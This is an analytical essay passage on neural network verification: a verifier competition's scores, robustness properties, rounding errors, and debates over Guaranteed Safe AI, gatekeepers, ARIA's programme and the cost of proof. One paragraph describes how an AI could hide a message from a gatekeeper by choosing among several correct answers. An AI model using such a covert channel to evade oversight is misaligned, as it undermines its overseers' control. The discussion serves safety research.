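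The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across the benchmarks. The participants vote on which benchmarks belong in the regular track, and the others go into an extended track with its own ranking.

Kaulen and colleagues report that the 2025 competition had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks, so a perfect score in the regular track was 1,600. Eight teams entered and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. By 2026, the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks, and the extended track had six. The table below gives the regular-track scores of the seven tools from 2025, and of Vibecheck. Its last column also counts missing or invalid counterexamples.

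| Tool | 2025 score (of 1,600) | 2026 score (of 2,400) | Wrong answers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,344.0 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | 2,278.6 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,813.6 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,725.5 | 94 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,149.5 | 0 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,055.5 | 1 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 489.3 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 450.8 | 2 |

The strongest tools use the methods of the worked example on a much larger scale. α,β-CROWN bounds ReLUs with straight lines whose slopes it adjusts automatically to get the tightest result. When it splits a unit, it uses the new condition when it recomputes the bounds. It handles many cases in parallel on a graphics processor.

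The ranking hides some differences between tools. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, found that the best verifiers complement one another. In the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not. An engineer with a particular network to verify would do well to try several tools.

### What the properties say

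Most of the properties in the competition are robustness properties. For an input *x* and a small distance δ, such a property requires that:

for every *x*′ with |*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ| ≤ δ for all *i*, the network gives *x*′ the same label as *x*

For a picture, this means that making each pixel a little lighter or darker cannot change the label. The allowed change is usually tiny. Several benchmarks let each colour value change by 1 or 2 steps out of 255. MetaRoom, an indoor object-recognition benchmark, covers camera movements on the scale of a hundredth of a millimetre, or rotations of a few ten-thousandths of a degree.

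The property refers to the label the network already gives *x*, which may be wrong, and covers only the neighbourhood of one picture. A proof for a thousand test pictures doesn't extend to the next one the camera takes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), a paper by verification researchers, deliberately calls what these tools check "properties" rather than "specifications".

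The size of a verified network means little without knowing which property was proved. In 2025 the networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, a well-known image classifier, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the properties set for it. Some properties covered changes to a single pixel, and others covered changes to as many as all 150,528 input values. The proofs apply to 18 small neighbourhoods of inputs, which are a tiny part of what such a network might receive in use.

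One of the smallest networks, with 275 parameters, was a controller for a simulated quadrotor. The property to be proved was that the controller keeps the aircraft stable within a given region of positions and speeds, which is much closer to what an engineer would want. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, proving the property in 68 and finding counterexamples in 12. No other tool proved it in any of them. Another benchmark, on safety certificates for controllers, requires proofs over a system's entire range of possible states. Its networks have a few thousand parameters and two to six inputs.

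People can specify what the ACAS Xu networks should do because the inputs are a few physical quantities, such as distance and speed. When a network's inputs are pixels, people usually verify robustness instead, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

A benchmark on aircraft taxiing gets round this by putting a second network in front of the one that steers. The second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent outside conditions. The combined network has only these four inputs, so a property can refer directly to where the aircraft is. Nine tools solved all 60 problems in 2026. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so they don't apply if a real camera records something else, such as glare on wet tarmac. The quadrotor proofs have a similar gap, because a small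 trained network stands in for the laws of motion.

The competition's specification language, VNN-LIB, has also limited which properties people could specify. The older version could not express a condition linking a network's outputs to its inputs. The taxiing benchmark needed one, so its designers altered the network to copy its inputs into its output. Ladner and colleagues describe a new version, released in 2026, that can express such conditions, as well as properties of several networks at once. All the regular benchmarks already support it.

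### When a counterexample depends on the machine

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but the result can depend on the computer. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 some inputs violated a property on the computer where a tool had found them but not on the one the organisers used for checking.

The cause was rounding. Computers store most fractions only approximately, so the order of additions can affect the last digits of a sum. In the standard format, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A network performs millions of such additions, and different processors do them in different orders. If an output lies almost exactly on the boundary between two labels, the label can depend on which processor runs the network.

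The organisers therefore published two sets of results for 2025. One accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly on the checking computer, and the other allowed an error of 0.000001. The looser rule made more counterexamples valid, so more of the other tools' proofs counted as wrong. The total number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking, and α,β-CROWN's score increased to a perfect 1,600. SobolBox, which samples points and does not attempt a proof, accounted for 382 of the 433 extra errors, and four other tools accounted for the remaining 51.

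These 51 proofs may have been correct. Ladner and colleagues point out that a tolerance relaxes the property being checked, so one tool may correctly prove the original property while another correctly finds a violation of the relaxed one. Under the compromise they adopted for 2026, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result to mark another tool's proof as wrong. They acknowledge that in such borderline cases any definition of a valid counterexample depends on the software and hardware.

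Many verifiers assume that a network computes with exact real numbers, but a network running on a vehicle uses rounded ones. The proof of Bentley's binary search had a similar flaw, since it ignored integer overflow. Some tools, including PyRAT, account for rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) goes further by applying eight general software verifiers to the code of neural networks. Its 912 verification problems include networks with up to 170,000 parameters, and the paper argues that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the code.

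Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. Agate, a newcomer in 2026, gave 955 wrong answers, many because of a last-minute mistake in how it wrote out its counterexamples. Errors like these are easy to catch, but in most cases the organisers learn of a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample.

In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in a benchmark of small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. No tool found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. ACT's result lowered α,β-CROWN's score by 38.5 points, most of what α,β-CROWN lost in the whole track. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed the images for which counterexamples were easy to find, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

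The organisers have responded with benchmarks whose answers they know in advance. One is the set built from 3-SAT problems. Another contains deliberately hidden counterexamples that the usual searches miss. On the second, α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer in the regular track, and NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers.

A proof assistant avoids most of this problem because a small program checks every step of the proof. The competition's tools mostly return a verdict without a checkable proof, so the whole verifier is part of the trusted computing base. Katz and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards that limited the error but did not guarantee soundness. Researchers have since developed tools that produce checkable proofs, and Ladner and colleagues list requiring such proofs as a long-term goal. Until then, a "verified" neural network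 has weaker assurance than seL4.

### What a higher score means

The competition clearly measures progress in verification tools. The ACAS Xu results are the best evidence, because the networks and properties have not changed since 2017. The total scores are much less informative because they depend on which benchmarks the participants choose. Ladner and colleagues list fixed benchmarks for comparing results across years as an idea for the future.

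A high score also doesn't mean that the networks are safe. Tools earn points for correct answers, whether they prove a property or find a counterexample, and more than a third of α,β-CROWN's correct answers in 2026 were counterexamples. On a benchmark of networks that recognise traffic signs, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points, although a car maker would consider the results terrible. It found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

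Scores also don't distinguish proofs from good guesses. When SobolBox reports that a property holds, its developer describes the result as "high-confidence but unsound". On the taxiing benchmark, it still received the same full marks as the tools that had proved their answers, because no one could contradict it.

The choice of problems matters too. α,β-CROWN's own team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. There is no sign that this was improper. The team removed many problems that a simple version of its own method could solve, and in a small field the people who build the tools are often the ones who know which problems are interesting. Benchmark designers also adapted networks to suit the verifiers. The benchmark based on YOLO, a popular system for detecting objects, replaces most of the original network with a much smaller one. Success on it shows that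 tools can handle the structure of such a system, but not whether they can handle one in use.

The competition mostly measures progress on its own benchmarks. It comes closest to measuring progress towards safe systems in the small control networks, where the property matters to engineers and the proof covers a whole region of operation. Even there, a separate argument has to connect the network to the machine around it. Researchers are working on that connection, and a smaller competition tests tools on entire control loops, but it included only four tools in 2026.

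Better verifiers alone would not be enough even for robustness. Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be robust and easy to verify, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per picture. One of these networks labelled 83.5% of the pictures correctly. For 66.0%, the verifier could also prove that no change of up to 2 steps in 255 would alter the label. It ran out of time on 6.6%, so a perfect verifier could have raised the proved share to 72.6% at most. For at least 10.9% of the pictures, the network gave the right label but a change too small to notice would have altered it, and only a different network could fix that. When Kaulen trained a network of the same design to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, it labelled only 57.2% of the pictures correctly.

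## The view that the harms that matter cannot be specified

A proof that small changes to a picture won't change the label a model gives it is useful to people who build camera systems, but it has little bearing on the harms people fear most from advanced AI, such as a new pathogen, a drone attack or convincing lies spread widely before an election. According to the technical explanation for the limited uptake, better verifiers would not help much with these harms, because nobody can write down the theorem a verifier should prove.

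Proponents of this view argue that a proof concerns formal objects, such as programs and numbers, while the harms happen to people in the world. Proving that a system will not cause a harm therefore requires a world model, a formal description of the system's environment from which a verifier can derive the effects of the system's actions. It also requires a formal specification of which effects count as harm. On this view, neither exists for most of the harms that people fear.

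### From a correct program to a safe landing

Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool, PropCheck, on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain faults in the program's logic, but it did not cover the physics of the landing or a defective transistor in the computer that ran the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%, which would be a worthwhile improvement but not a guarantee of a safe landing.

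Biology is much harder to model than a landing. Suppose someone wanted to prove that a newly designed virus is harmless to humans by simulating an infection. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a stripped-down cell of two billion atoms, which was about the limit of what anyone could do. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and an infection can last years. Simulating the infection would also require data to start from. Scientists at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

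With text, it isn't clear what to model. A chatbot's reply might end up in a private email, a political speech or a post that millions of people read, and its effect depends on the minds of the people it reaches. The specification is no easier to write, since even a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

These examples show that exact simulation is out of reach, but not that a proof needs it. The seL4 proof used a model of the processor that leaves out nearly all of its physics, and the proof has held up well. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason why approximate models are not enough.

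### A car that has to brake

Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and his colleagues have studied this problem since 2016. One of their examples is a car that brakes by itself. A neural network looks for obstacles in camera images, and a controller applies the brakes. To verify the car, engineers need a model of it, a model of its surroundings, and the property they want to prove.

When engineers can't predict part of a system's surroundings, they usually let that part of the model do anything within set limits and prove the property for every case. This works well for many machines but badly for traffic. If the other vehicles in the model may do anything, one of them can always swerve into the car, and the verifier will report a crash that no design could have prevented. Engineers therefore have to restrict what the modeled drivers can do, or assign probabilities to their actions.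 Those restrictions come from driving data, and a real driver may break them.

Another well-known problem is specifying a pedestrian in pixels. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels can take 256^1,800,000 forms, a number with more than four million digits. Seshia and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. The car must keep a minimum distance from every object, and engineers can work backwards from this rule to find which of the network's mistakes matter. For example, mistaking a van for a lorry may be harmless, but missing the van may cause a crash.

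Their other challenges concern the learned component itself, the speed of verification tools, and methods for designing systems to be correct from the outset. They present all of this as a research programme, and engineers have applied their tools to industrial driving and aerospace systems. Their proposal also weakens the argument that harm can't be specified. For a car, much of the relevant harm can be stated as a distance, although the world model remains the harder part.

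### Software without a specification

Specification can be the obstacle to verification even when there is no physical world to model. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article from the formal verification company Galois, compares the GCC compiler with a web browser. Verifying GCC would be extremely expensive, but people know how to do it, since CompCert is already a formally verified C compiler. Verifying a browser would fail at the outset because nobody can say precisely what a browser should do.

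The article's main example is the PDF file format, which is hard to specify even though it has a published standard and many implementations. Users tend to blame the PDF reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair malformed files, each slightly differently. In a large collection, most files are neither clearly valid nor clearly bad. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of PDF for SafeDocs, a DARPA project, but the result neither matched what real PDF readers do nor settled what they should do.

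Galois concludes that compilers, microkernels, parsers and cryptographic libraries are a small and unrepresentative group. It predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify all of these and then get stuck. This conclusion is credible because Galois sells verification and would benefit from the opposite one. But it mainly concerns specifications that cover everything a system does. The article also mentions the programming language Rust, whose compiler guarantees that a program written in its safe subset makes no memory errors, whatever the program is for. A partial specification like this can rule out one kind of harm without specifying the rest of the system's behavior.

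### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues agree that a proof about harm needs a world model and a specification, and they propose to build both. The 17 authors include Seshia, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Clark Barrett, who helped create Reluplex. In their scheme, a verifier checks an AI system's outputs or behaviour against a safety specification, using a world model to work out the consequences.

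Suppose a neural network steers a delivery drone that must never cross a certain fence. According to the world model, the drone moves at most 10 metres between decisions, and a simple backup controller can always stop it within 15 metres. Before each move, a program called a gatekeeper checks whether the drone would still be at least 15 metres from the fence afterwards. If so, the move goes ahead; otherwise, the backup controller stops the drone. At 30 metres from the fence, the gatekeeper allows any move, because the drone would still be at least 20 metres away. At 20 metres, a 10-metre move straight towards the fence would leave only 10, so the backup controller takes over.

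If the drone starts at least 15 metres from the fence, every permitted move keeps it at least that far away, and the backup always has room to stop it. By induction, the drone never crosses the fence, however badly the network behaves. As with the boundary monitor that Goodloe describes, nobody has to understand the network, and its size makes no difference to the proof. But the proof depends on the world model, so if a strong tailwind doubles the stopping distance, the drone may cross the fence even though every step of the proof is correct.

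Dalrymple and colleagues therefore allow a guarantee to be a bound on probability. In their simplest case, the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the system satisfies the specification for *n* steps. The specification then holds in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the drone makes one decision per second, an hour's flight has 3,600 steps. With an ε of one in a million, the bound is 99.6%. With an ε of one in a thousand, it is below 3%, which is practically no guarantee. The value of ε has to come from flight tests, weather records and judgement, because no proof can supply it. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the kind of evidence that proof was supposed to improve on.

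The paper ranks the components by how much safety they would provide. World models range from none, through learned simulators that nobody can inspect, to models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Verifiers have eleven levels, from casual testing to proofs short enough for a person to read, and only the top three count as strong. The paper expresses doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both accurate and readable. It suggests listing a range of things each person might do and checking the specification against all of them. This brings back the problem of the swerving car, because a range wide enough to be safe may make every useful action look dangerous.

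Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which is true but may leave a very weak bound. The second is that an AI capable of reliably carrying out complicated, dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is less convincing, because a plan needs only one route that works, not the coverage of every route that a guarantee requires, and people can't inspect a model inside an AI. The third is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage because outsiders can challenge written assumptions, though writing them down doesn't make them more likely to be true.

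A gatekeeper might also miss something that nobody thought to specify. An AI could hide a message in its answer to a permitted question, for example by choosing among several correct answers. Defenders of the proposal suggest requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, so its choice would convey at most one bit of information. This could work for a mathematical problem with one solution, but few requests to a chatbot have only one good answer.

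Proponents of the approach acknowledge that it is hard to apply to chatbots, the most widely used products of machine learning. To specify that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, engineers would need a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on the circumstances of the person who follows the advice. They could instead require that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then need a reliable way to find out what a network believes. A measurable substitute for harm could also fail, since a capable system may satisfy the measure while still doing harm. In a reply to critics, one leading proponent later conceded that the approach is not promising for making chatbots safe.

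### The claim that proof is the only path

Two of the 17 authors had already made a much stronger claim. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that proof is the only path to guaranteed control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. They maintain that people can precisely model physical, digital and social systems. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, has a laboratory synthesise it and releases it from drones. They argue that proofs could stop the attack at every stage, because none of the design software, computer chips, DNA synthesiser or drones would operate without a proof of safety. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk that December, Tegmark (2023) describes the aim as making harm "impossible according to the laws of physics".

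"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" bases its claim that proof is the only path on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI might find.

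The conclusion is correct for a single computer with an exact description. In principle, someone could list every state the computer can reach, which would either reveal a violation of the property or prove that there is none. The list may be far too long to be practical, since even one kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states.

The conclusion doesn't follow for the outside world. Suppose the axioms describe human biology incompletely and don't imply that a certain virus is harmless. The theorem then shows only that the virus does harm in some situation that fits the axioms, and that situation may be biologically impossible for a reason the axioms leave out. A missing proof can mean either that the system is unsafe or that the scientists don't know enough.

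An older objection is that a safety proof based on current physics might lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel making this objection. The problem seems minor. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the specification can require a system to stay within conditions where current theories are known to be accurate. They acknowledge the more serious difficulty that even perfect physics would not reveal whether a molecule is toxic without facts about human cells.

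Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will generally not be neural networks. Networks would discover useful methods, and people or other AI systems would turn those methods into ordinary code with proofs. Tegmark's *Provably Safe AI* (2025) still favours using networks to write verified code over deploying them directly. This would avoid verifying a large network, but someone would still have to specify what the code should do.

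The two proposals are easy to confuse because they share authors and vocabulary. Goldhaber and Omohundro (2024), in *Provably Safe AI*, treat Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 proposal as one strategy within Guaranteed Safe AI. Dalrymple and colleagues accept bounds on probability, recommend using their approach alongside other methods such as ordinary testing, and say that there may be other ways to get a guarantee. Critics who show that nobody can make harm physically impossible have answered Tegmark and Omohundro, but they have not shown that a useful bound on the probability of harm is unattainable.

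### Three specifications for a DNA synthesizer

Critics and defenders have argued most concretely about machines that make DNA to order. Critics say that proving such a machine safe would require simulating a human body, which they consider impossible. Defenders reply that the proposal was only to stop a machine from making certain known pathogens. Both sides can cite the same paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which lists synthesizers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the easy early projects, but elsewhere describes an AI that would verify, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful applications stays below a set bound.

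The easy project needs only a blocklist *L* of dangerous sequences:

for every order *s* that the machine fills, no sequence in *L* occurs anywhere in *s*

This is a statement about strings of letters, and proving it for the machine's software should be no harder in kind than proving that a sorting routine works. The proof needs no model of the human body. But the statement doesn't cover a new pathogen, or a known one changed enough to escape the list. It also allows a customer to order harmless-looking pieces and join them afterwards. The machine's hardware needs protection too, since an attacker might bypass the software.

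An allowlist avoids some of these gaps by letting the machine make only sequences that a biosafety board has approved. Omohundro has since said that he and Tegmark had this in mind, and that they never proposed an automatic test of which sequences are safe for humans. However, their 2023 paper describes AI systems for biochemical design that would produce only designs that were "provably safe for humans", which suggests something broader. The software proof for an allowlist is again straightforward, but overall safety depends on the board's judgement. Researchers would also have to wait for approval whenever they needed a new sequence, and making new sequences is a large part of what they use these machines for.

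A third specification is meant to capture the biology without simulating a whole body. One defender proposes comparing every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus cannot infect people. The test is deliberately cautious and would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is far more practical than simulating 36 trillion cells, but the defender acknowledges that it is still beyond current capabilities. It also covers only human infection, so it would miss a sequence that encodes a crop disease or a poison that acts without entering cells.

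The blocklist is the easiest of the three to prove but leaves out the most harm. The biological test comes closest to what people care about, but nobody can yet carry it out. The same pattern holds for another example the defenders favour, a computer that nobody can log into without valid credentials. That property is fairly easy to state, but it doesn't stop a thief who has persuaded an employee to hand over a password.

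### A bet on a lock

A sceptic commenting on Goldhaber and Omohundro's post offered to bet up to $10,000 that several of the projects it proposed would fail. The sceptic had attended the workshop where *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was drafted and had turned down an offer to co-author it. They supported formal methods research as part of a varied portfolio but rejected many of the paper's central claims.

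One of the paper's authors accepted the bet on a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. The sceptic wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has produced a verified design and made at least three working copies. The other side wins if experts have made credible attempts to pick such a lock by the end of 2027 and failed. The design must be public and allow at least a thousand different keys. The two also named an arbiter, partly because they couldn't say in advance exactly what counts as picking a lock. Another commenter pointed out that finding a good definition is a large part of proving that a lock can't be picked.

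The lock is a good test because it is small and has a simple purpose, but is also a physical object that people will attack in ways its designers didn't expect. If nobody can verify a lock, the prospects for verified drones and laboratories look poor. But a missed deadline would be weaker evidence than a picked lock, since it might only mean that nobody put in the money and effort.

The sceptic's strongest objection is that advocates use closed, well-understood settings to show that guarantees are feasible, but cite powerful general-purpose AI to explain why they are important. One advocate, replying to critics, accepted much of the point about feasibility. He or she agreed that Guaranteed Safe AI suits power grids and supply chains better than conversation, and that each application may be narrow, but argued that engineers could build many of them. The two sides still dispute whether enough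 narrow applications would protect against a general system that people can also use without any gatekeeper.

The sceptic also thought that monitoring a system for unexpected behaviour would be pointless if its safety were guaranteed. This objection is unfair, because a guarantee relative to a world model does not establish that the model is right, and a monitor can check some of the model's assumptions. But the objection does suggest that "guarantee" is a misleading word for the proposal. A newsletter called *Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* dropped the phrase in late 2025, and its new name is a question about whether formal methods can secure AI. Its editor still liked the 2024 paper but felt that "guarantee" did not convey the idea of one imperfect layer of protection among several. He also wanted to concentrate on less speculative work in AI security.

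### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has backed a practical trial of these ideas through its *Safeguarded AI* programme, which has a budget of £59 million according to its web page. The original thesis of Dalrymple, the programme's first director, dates from early 2024 and divided the work among three groups. One would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. Another would train AI systems to use those tools. The third would apply the results to physical and commercial systems, such as energy grids and supply chains. The plan was for successful demonstrations to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

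In November 2025, ARIA dropped the machine learning part shortly before applications for its main award closed. Dalrymple writes in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he would probably have chosen none of the applicants. General-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to the tools.

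ARIA later cancelled the second round of physical applications too, but let first-round projects finish. It turned this part of the programme towards cybersecurity. Nora Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 paper, succeeded Dalrymple as director. Her new thesis for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), attributes the changes to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of timely international agreement on gatekeepers. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with verified software. One call for proposals, open until July 2026, sought teams to build and verify security-critical components and teams to attack them, much as in HACMS.

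Faster progress made it unnecessary to train special AI systems for the programme, and the weaker prospects for agreement affect whether people would use gatekeepers. The second is a serious problem for the original plan, but neither reason concerns whether anyone can write an adequate world model or specification, so ARIA was not admitting that the original idea had failed. ARIA also says that events disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Someone who can run a dangerous model at home has no need to send its outputs through a gatekeeper, even one that works perfectly.

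The changes don't support the original idea either. ARIA cancelled the round of physical applications that would have tested it most directly. One first-round team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. This suggests that useful world models are possible in a narrow commercial setting, but it is far from a guarantee about a powerful AI acting in the world.

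The move to cybersecurity fits the view that specification is the main obstacle, since people have written the best specifications for software, but ARIA also had other reasons for the choice. Dalrymple wanted results sooner and expected software projects to provide faster feedback. His leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between critical systems such as power grids and air traffic control. Someone confident that physical harms could be specified might still have started with cybersecurity.

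Ammann still holds to the wider aim. The programme continues to fund research on specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, and it lists medical devices and power grids among the possible applications. A guarantee that held up in a working power grid would be much better evidence about the original proposal than a verified firewall. The programme also funds work on a practical objection from critics, who asked how a regulator could know that a proof describes the machine actually in use. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann has left open whether it will invite another round of applications before then.

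## The view that proof cost too much and nobody required it

Software is rarely verified, even when verifying it wouldn't require a model of something as complex as a virus or a crowded road. *Formal Methods in Industry*, by ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, surveys successful uses of formal methods but also says that most software projects lack the discipline of other branches of engineering. Most companies still don't prove their programs correct, even though poor software costs the United States at least $2.41 trillion a year, according to an estimate cited in the paper.

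Companies whose products were far simpler than machine learning systems, with properties much easier to specify, also went without proof because it did not pay. On the economic view, the limited uptake in machine learning therefore needs no explanation specific to neural networks.

### What a verified line costs

Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, put the cost of seL4's correctness proof at $362 per line of code, plus $78 for the security proofs. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a system certified at EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for rating product security. EAL6 requires only a partly formal model of the design, so on these figures seL4 has stronger evidence at less than half the price.

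The comparison is somewhat favorable to seL4, because the $1,000 covers designing, building and certifying a system, while the $362 is for a proof. Half of the paper's authors also worked for General Dynamics, which sold secure kernels. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Heiser puts the cost of designing, writing and proving seL4 at less than $400 per line, excluding tools that other projects could reuse. The two sources give similar amounts but differ somewhat on what the money paid for.

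Conventional software is cheaper still. Heiser compares seL4 with Pistachio, an earlier microkernel built without assurance in a similar university setting. Pistachio cost between a third and a half as much as seL4, which implies about $130 to $200 per line. This estimate excludes the later cost of finding and fixing Pistachio's bugs.

At seL4's rate of $362 per line, a proof for a million lines of code would cost $362 million. This is probably far too low, because the microkerneldude post reports that effort grows roughly with the square of a program's size. Treating seL4 as 10,000 lines with a proof that cost $3.6 million, the cost for *n* lines would be:

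$3.6 million × (*n* / 10,000)²

By that rule, verifying a million lines would cost $36 billion. Nobody has tested the rule near this size, and a large program made of mostly independent parts should cost much less to verify than one whose parts are closely intertwined. But a company would struggle to justify even the lower cost to its shareholders if customers were content with the unverified version.

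Potts and colleagues propose to avoid most of this cost by verifying only a small core, as the HACMS engineers did, perhaps a few tens of thousands of lines in a system of a million. Verifying 30,000 lines would cost about $11 million at the flat rate and $33 million under the square rule. Cost is therefore a fairly weak objection to verifying a small core, though it remains a strong objection to verifying everything.

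### The VAX security kernel

In the 1980s, the US government tried to create a market for high-assurance computers. Teams that the military hired to break into its systems seemed to succeed every time, even after expensive repairs. Officials concluded that a system might survive an attack only because the attackers were unimaginative. They wanted a mathematical definition of security and a small kernel that enforced it.

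David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the Mitre Corporation supplied the standard definition. It gives every program and file a level, such as unclassified, secret or top secret. If *L* stands for the level, the two main rules are:

a program *p* may read a file *f* only if *L*(*p*) ≥ *L*(*f*)

a program may read *f* and write to *g* at the same time only if *L*(*g*) ≥ *L*(*f*)

The second rule deals with programs that contain an enemy's hidden code. Suppose a general uses a word processor with hidden code for copying top-secret reports into an unclassified file. The kernel blocks the copy, so nobody needs to inspect the word processor.

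The Department of Defense published its rating criteria, known as the Orange Book, in 1985. For A1, the highest rating, a developer had to use an approved verification tool to help show that the system's specification obeyed a security model. The criteria did not require proof about the code. A trained specialist could verify perhaps two to six lines of code a day, and there were probably fewer than 200 of them.

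The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation conceived a kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and designed it for an A1 rating. The kernel was a virtual machine monitor, which lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart. A prototype was running by 1984. To stop anyone from planting a back door, the engineers kept their development machine in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and off the company's network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 statements. The team never finished the formal specification, which would have exceeded 12,000 lines.

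Full field tests outside the company began in late 1989 and went very well. The team was confident that the kernel could earn its A1 rating. But Digital cancelled the product around 1990, before selling any.

Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, had concluded that too few customers would buy the kernel and that cancelling it was better than supporting an unprofitable product. By then the kernel's intended hardware was slow and expensive compared with newer VAX machines. To save time, the team had left out support for Ethernet, the common way to connect computers, and potential users complained. Many customers were also moving from shared computers to individual workstations. Export controls on highly rated systems would probably have obstructed sales even to close NATO allies. Some of Lipner's colleagues still thought there were enough buyers. Two decades later, Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko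 (2012) drew lessons on design and assurance from the project in *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*.

Honeywell had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to earn an A1 rating. It sold fewer than 30 copies and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a new version, its marketing staff estimated that A1 would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, the next rating down. The main difference between the two ratings was the formal verification, so this figure is a rough estimate of the demand for proof. Honeywell dropped the formal work and aimed for B3.

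The government said it needed high-assurance systems, but its purchasing officers often waived or weakened the requirement. Evaluation could take years, which made the rated products expensive and out of date, so buyers chose newer, less secure ones. Low sales then raised the price per copy further.

Digital's failure shows that even a government's written request for proof can fail to create demand if the government's own buyers are free to ignore it. The cost of proof does not fully explain the failure, since the team never completed the formal work and much of the delay had other causes.

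### The industries that adopted formal methods

Railways are the standard example of success with formal methods. Engineers used one called B to develop the safety software for the driverless line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998. A railway supplier has to satisfy a safety authority before its trains can carry passengers, and it can spread the cost of a proof over the decades that customers expect the equipment to last.

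Aircraft makers also need official approval before they can sell an aircraft. DO-178C, the industry's guidelines for airborne software, has included a supplement on formal methods since 2011. Potts and colleagues complain that certification schemes still require some tests that a proof makes redundant, so a manufacturer may pay for both the proof and the tests.

Chip makers have a different reason to pay for proof, because they cannot repair a circuit after they have sold it. A flaw discovered in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994 made it divide certain numbers incorrectly. Intel took a $475 million charge over the flaw, enough to pay for more than a hundred proofs the size of seL4's. Intel and other chip makers then used formal verification much more, especially for arithmetic.

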